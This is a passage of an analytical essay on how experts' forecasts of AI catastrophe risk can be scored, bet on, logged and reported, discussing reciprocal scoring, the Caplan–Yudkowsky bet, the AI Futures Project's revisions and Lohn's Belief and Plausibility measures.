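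They illustrate the logic with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, say 100 million after a quick search, or build a serious model and say 500 million. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Any of the three answers could become a stable choice, because nobody gains by being the odd one out. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they can win only by doing it too. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, explains the same point with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

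Karger and colleagues tested this in June 2021 by asking 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. The researchers told one group that the five people closest to the true outcomes would win $100 each, and another that the five closest to a panel of superforecasters would win. In a third group, a random draw decided the winners. The typical person was about equally accurate in the first two groups, and less accurate in the third. On a second measure, which also covered how uncertain people said they were, rewarding closeness to the true outcomes worked slightly better than rewarding closeness to the superforecasters.

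The result shows that people will work for this kind of reward, but the reward in the experiment still depended indirectly on true outcomes, because the superforecasters whose answers people had to predict were themselves competing for prizes based on those outcomes. A question about extinction lacks that safeguard. If two panels forecast extinction by predicting each other, only their members' honesty and skill tie the forecasts to reality. Participants also forecast each quantity only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward makes people update.

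The obvious objection is that the method rewards conformity. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares both about being right and about matching the others. If α is the weight on being right and π the weight on matching, the best forecast to submit is

forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected median of the others) / (α + π)

In their model, each forecaster's best guess about the others' estimates is her own estimate, because she has one unbiased piece of information and no reason to think that others see things differently. AI experts know that others do see things differently. Suppose an expert privately puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, expects the other panel's median to be 2%, and cares three times as much about matching that median as about being right. She will submit 6.5%. If she then reads something that doubles her private estimate to 40%, but doubts that the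 other panel has seen it, she will submit 11.5%. Her forecast has risen by only 5 points although her belief has risen by 20, so the scoring rule itself has produced slow updating.

Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With a team of 12, the chance is 28%. Even on a large team, one person finding an argument doesn't move the median unless others accept it. Karger and colleagues also suggest recruiting people with excellent records, so that nobody has a reason to expect bias from the other side.

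That last remedy assumes that careful people looking at the same evidence will reach similar answers, which they haven't done on AI. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. An expert's answer under this method depends largely on which panel they are rewarded for matching. Going by the tournament's final medians for extinction by 2100, an expert rewarded for matching the superforecasters should say about 0.38%, and one rewarded for matching other experts should say about 3%.

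Organisers can reduce the damage by asking forecasters both what they believe and what they think the other group will say, and rewarding only the second answer, so that forecasters can answer the first honestly. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend using reciprocal scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores, and extending them to other judgments, such as which explanations are insightful and which questions are worth asking. Used this way, reciprocal scoring tests whether people understand their opponents without rewarding them for revising their own p(doom).

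### Scoring what will happen sooner

Organisers can instead score forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These were some of their predictions:

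| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon revised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, soon revised to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
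| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Scores like these give people prompt and specific feedback. Someone who expected revenue to triple, and saw it grow much faster, has learned something about their own judgment but may not have learned anything about catastrophe. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the results gave neither side a reason to adopt the other's view. The 2022 tournament's early results were similarly inconclusive. Near-term scores should affect a p(doom) only if the forecaster has said beforehand how the two are connected, as participants did when they chose cruxes for the Forecasting Research Institute.

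Questions closer to danger are harder to score. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of the risks from its models in four areas. OpenAI raised three of them, and the median forecasts for those increases had been 60%, 30% and 65%. The average Brier score of those medians is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. The fourth question, on AI's power to persuade people, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Any forecast that depends on a company's own ratings has this weakness, since the company can change its rating system before the forecast is scored.

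Another risk is that people who are good at predicting benchmark scores will gain unearned authority on extinction risk. The skills needed to forecast the two overlap, but nobody knows by how much.

### Betting on the end of the world

Betting makes it expensive to hold an outdated belief. In an ordinary prediction market, someone who thinks a candidate has a 70% chance of winning should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the candidate wins. But a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worth nothing, however likely the buyer thinks extinction is, because no one would be alive to spend the money.

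The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem in 2017 with a bet that paid the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not destroyed the world by 1 January 2030. The bet has about three years to run.

The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems. If he values money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, after inflation, he gains on average only if he puts the chance of doom by then above 50%. If he discounts later money by 5% a year, he breaks even at about 6%. For Caplan, who considers doom very unlikely, the bet is a loan that earns about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone with a high p(doom) who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better to take that loan, because the bank also couldn't collect if the world ended.

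The bet also doesn't reward either man for changing his mind. The price has been fixed since 2017, so neither will gain by announcing a new probability in 2027. A market with daily trading would encourage updating more, but traders would have to lend money for years to people who don't expect to repay it. A public bet may even make both sides more committed to their views, since everyone will see on a set date who lost.

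Unlike bets on catastrophe itself, bets on what AI can do can be settled while the winner is still able to collect. In February 2022, Christiano recorded a disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. They staked no money. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky won, he should get one "bit" of credit, meaning that observers should double the odds that Yudkowsky's view of AI progress was the better one. Yudkowsky won when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

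An observer who trusted both men equally should therefore have moved from 50% to about 67% in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have moved only to about 52% in Christiano's favour, because both men had expected that result. Agreeing on these figures in advance makes it harder to dismiss the result later. But the dispute was about how suddenly AI would improve, and the bet didn't specify what either man's p(doom) should become. A result that only doubles the odds is also weak evidence for settling such a large disagreement, and Christiano said they would have learned more from a larger set of bets.

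Bets take effort to arrange, and their wording is easy to dispute. They also favour people who enjoy betting and can afford to lose. An expert at a company or public agency might not be allowed to bet on their employer's products.

### Keeping a log

A revision log is a public list of someone's estimates, with the date and reason for each change. Carlsmith's note on his 2021 report was a log with one entry. A fuller log would have reminded Robins of the 8% estimate he had reached in a debate.

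The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has done something similar with forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. In December 2025 it released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. It said this was mainly because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, after progress was faster than he had expected.

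These entries let readers see why the estimate changed each time, which they couldn't tell from the numbers alone. The first revision mostly corrected the group's own method, and the second was largely a response to news. The revisions also moved in opposite directions, which is mildly reassuring because slow updating tends to produce revisions in the same direction, although two revisions are far too few for Nordhaus's test.

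Publishing estimates on a regular schedule could make changing them less embarrassing. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, people stick to an answer because the audience takes switching as a sign of ignorance. If an expert publishes an estimate every quarter and usually changes it a little, the audience can infer much less about the expert's competence from a change. The expert also doesn't need a startling event to justify a change, which should make it easier to revise an estimate after finding a flaw in their own reasoning.

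Nobody appears to have compared forecasters who keep a log with similar forecasters who don't. A log could slow updating instead of encouraging it. Forecasters see their old number each time they use the log, which can anchor the new estimate, and a long row of 10%s may feel like something to defend. They could reduce this risk by writing down a new estimate before looking at the old one.

Revisions can also attract unflattering attention. In January 2026, *The Guardian* described the AI Futures Project's revision as a leading expert delaying the possible destruction of humanity. Readers who had taken 2027 as a firm prediction could conclude that it had failed, although Kokotajlo's own median when the scenario came out was 2028. An expert who sees this happen to a colleague may decide it is safer not to publish revisions.

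The AI Futures Project's revisions concern dates. A log of changes to a p(doom) would need more care, because every entry would have to use the same definition and end date and record how much weight the author gives to other people's views.

### Showing how little is known

Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% might have studied the question for ten years or ten minutes. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability doesn't show this difference, and proposes two other measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

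Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. Your Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because every side except the two blank ones could have a star. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures your ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more sides.

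For AI, experts would divide 100% among three parts: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn calculates the probability as

p = C / (C + N)

An expert with C at 25%, N at 75% and no ignorance has a p(doom) of 25%, and so does one with C at 0.1%, N at 0.3% and ignorance at 99.6%. The first has weighed a lot of evidence, and the second has hardly any.

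Reporting all three figures could reveal updating that a single number conceals. Suppose an expert starts with C at 5%, N at 15% and ignorance at 80%, and after a year of research the figures are 20%, 60% and 20%. The expert's p(doom) is 25% both times, so an observer might call the expert stubborn. The three figures show that the expert has learned a great deal, and that the new evidence pointed both ways in the same proportion as the old. Admitting ignorance should also make later revisions less embarrassing.

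Lohn uses the same method to examine the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, whose starting medians were 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had strong evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group had almost none either way. They would then disagree about how good the reasons for reassurance are, not about how strong the case for catastrophe is. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for these figures, and Lohn thinks their written arguments suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

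The method becomes awkward when analysts combine several experts' answers. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. What the pair imply together depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on the rule for handling conflict:

| What the remainder means | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
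| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule discards the part on which the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who read the same papers about AI do not. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that people have had more practice estimating probabilities.

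A simple range, such as 3% to 30%, is easier to understand, but its author can respond to almost any news by saying that the answer is still in the range. A range is also hard to score, and someone who wants to avoid being wrong can make it wider. It helps with updating only if its author says what it means and later checks whether it held. For example, the author could state a 90% chance that their own estimate in two years will fall inside the range.

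Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the risk and how strong it is against it. The extra questions would take an interviewer about a minute. They would probably do more good than the mathematics, because the public could compare the answers with the expert's reasons the next time the expert gives a probability, whether or not it has changed.

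### Whether to publish numbers at all

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They consider three ways to estimate them. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgment, which they consider little better than a guess when nobody can check it.

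Forecasting records provide little evidence about the accuracy of very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent, unprecedented disasters, another gives each 0.1%, and none happens. The chance of seeing no disasters was 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. The evidence therefore favours the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

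This is a strong argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but a weaker one for keeping the number private. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing AI catastrophe and how far to restrict companies, and those decisions imply some view of how likely catastrophe is. A policy that halves the risk lowers it by 10 percentage points if it starts at 20%, but by only 0.05 points if it starts at 0.1%. Few costly policies are worthwhile at both levels, and nobody can challenge the estimate officials are using unless they state it.

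Defenders of explicit numbers also point out that words convey probabilities poorly. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. When AI experts call the risk "real" or "not negligible", the wording could be hiding an even wider disagreement. Karger defends collecting forecasts on similar grounds, arguing that policy disagreements are much harder to discuss without a set of probabilities to refer to.

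Stating a number reveals disagreement more reliably than it reveals error. No event before 2100 can show that a p(doom) of 10% by that date was too high, and an estimate with no definition of catastrophe and no deadline can't be wrong at all. The defence of public estimates therefore applies best to those that define catastrophe, set a deadline and come with predictions for the next few years.

If experts stopped giving numbers, the public would lose some of its most useful information about this debate. It wouldn't know that superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about eight, or that the head of a leading AI company has put the chance of things going very badly at 25% while continuing to build the technology. Journalists would still ask experts how worried they were, but would have to judge the answers by tone, which favours whoever sounds most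 certain. Officials and investors could still ask for estimates in private, so the loss would fall mainly on everyone else.

If experts kept their estimates private, outsiders would also find it much harder to see whether they respond to evidence. Readers would not know that Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate if he had not published the first one.

Surveys that publish only group figures let the public see the range of opinion and how it changes, while individuals can revise their answers without embarrassment. But they hide who holds which view, and so hide any connection between people's estimates and their financial interests. Experts could also record dated estimates with a trusted archive that releases them under their names after five years. This would preserve a record of how each person updated, without an immediate audience. The Federal Reserve's experience after 1993 suggests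 that even a five-year delay wouldn't remove the pressure entirely.
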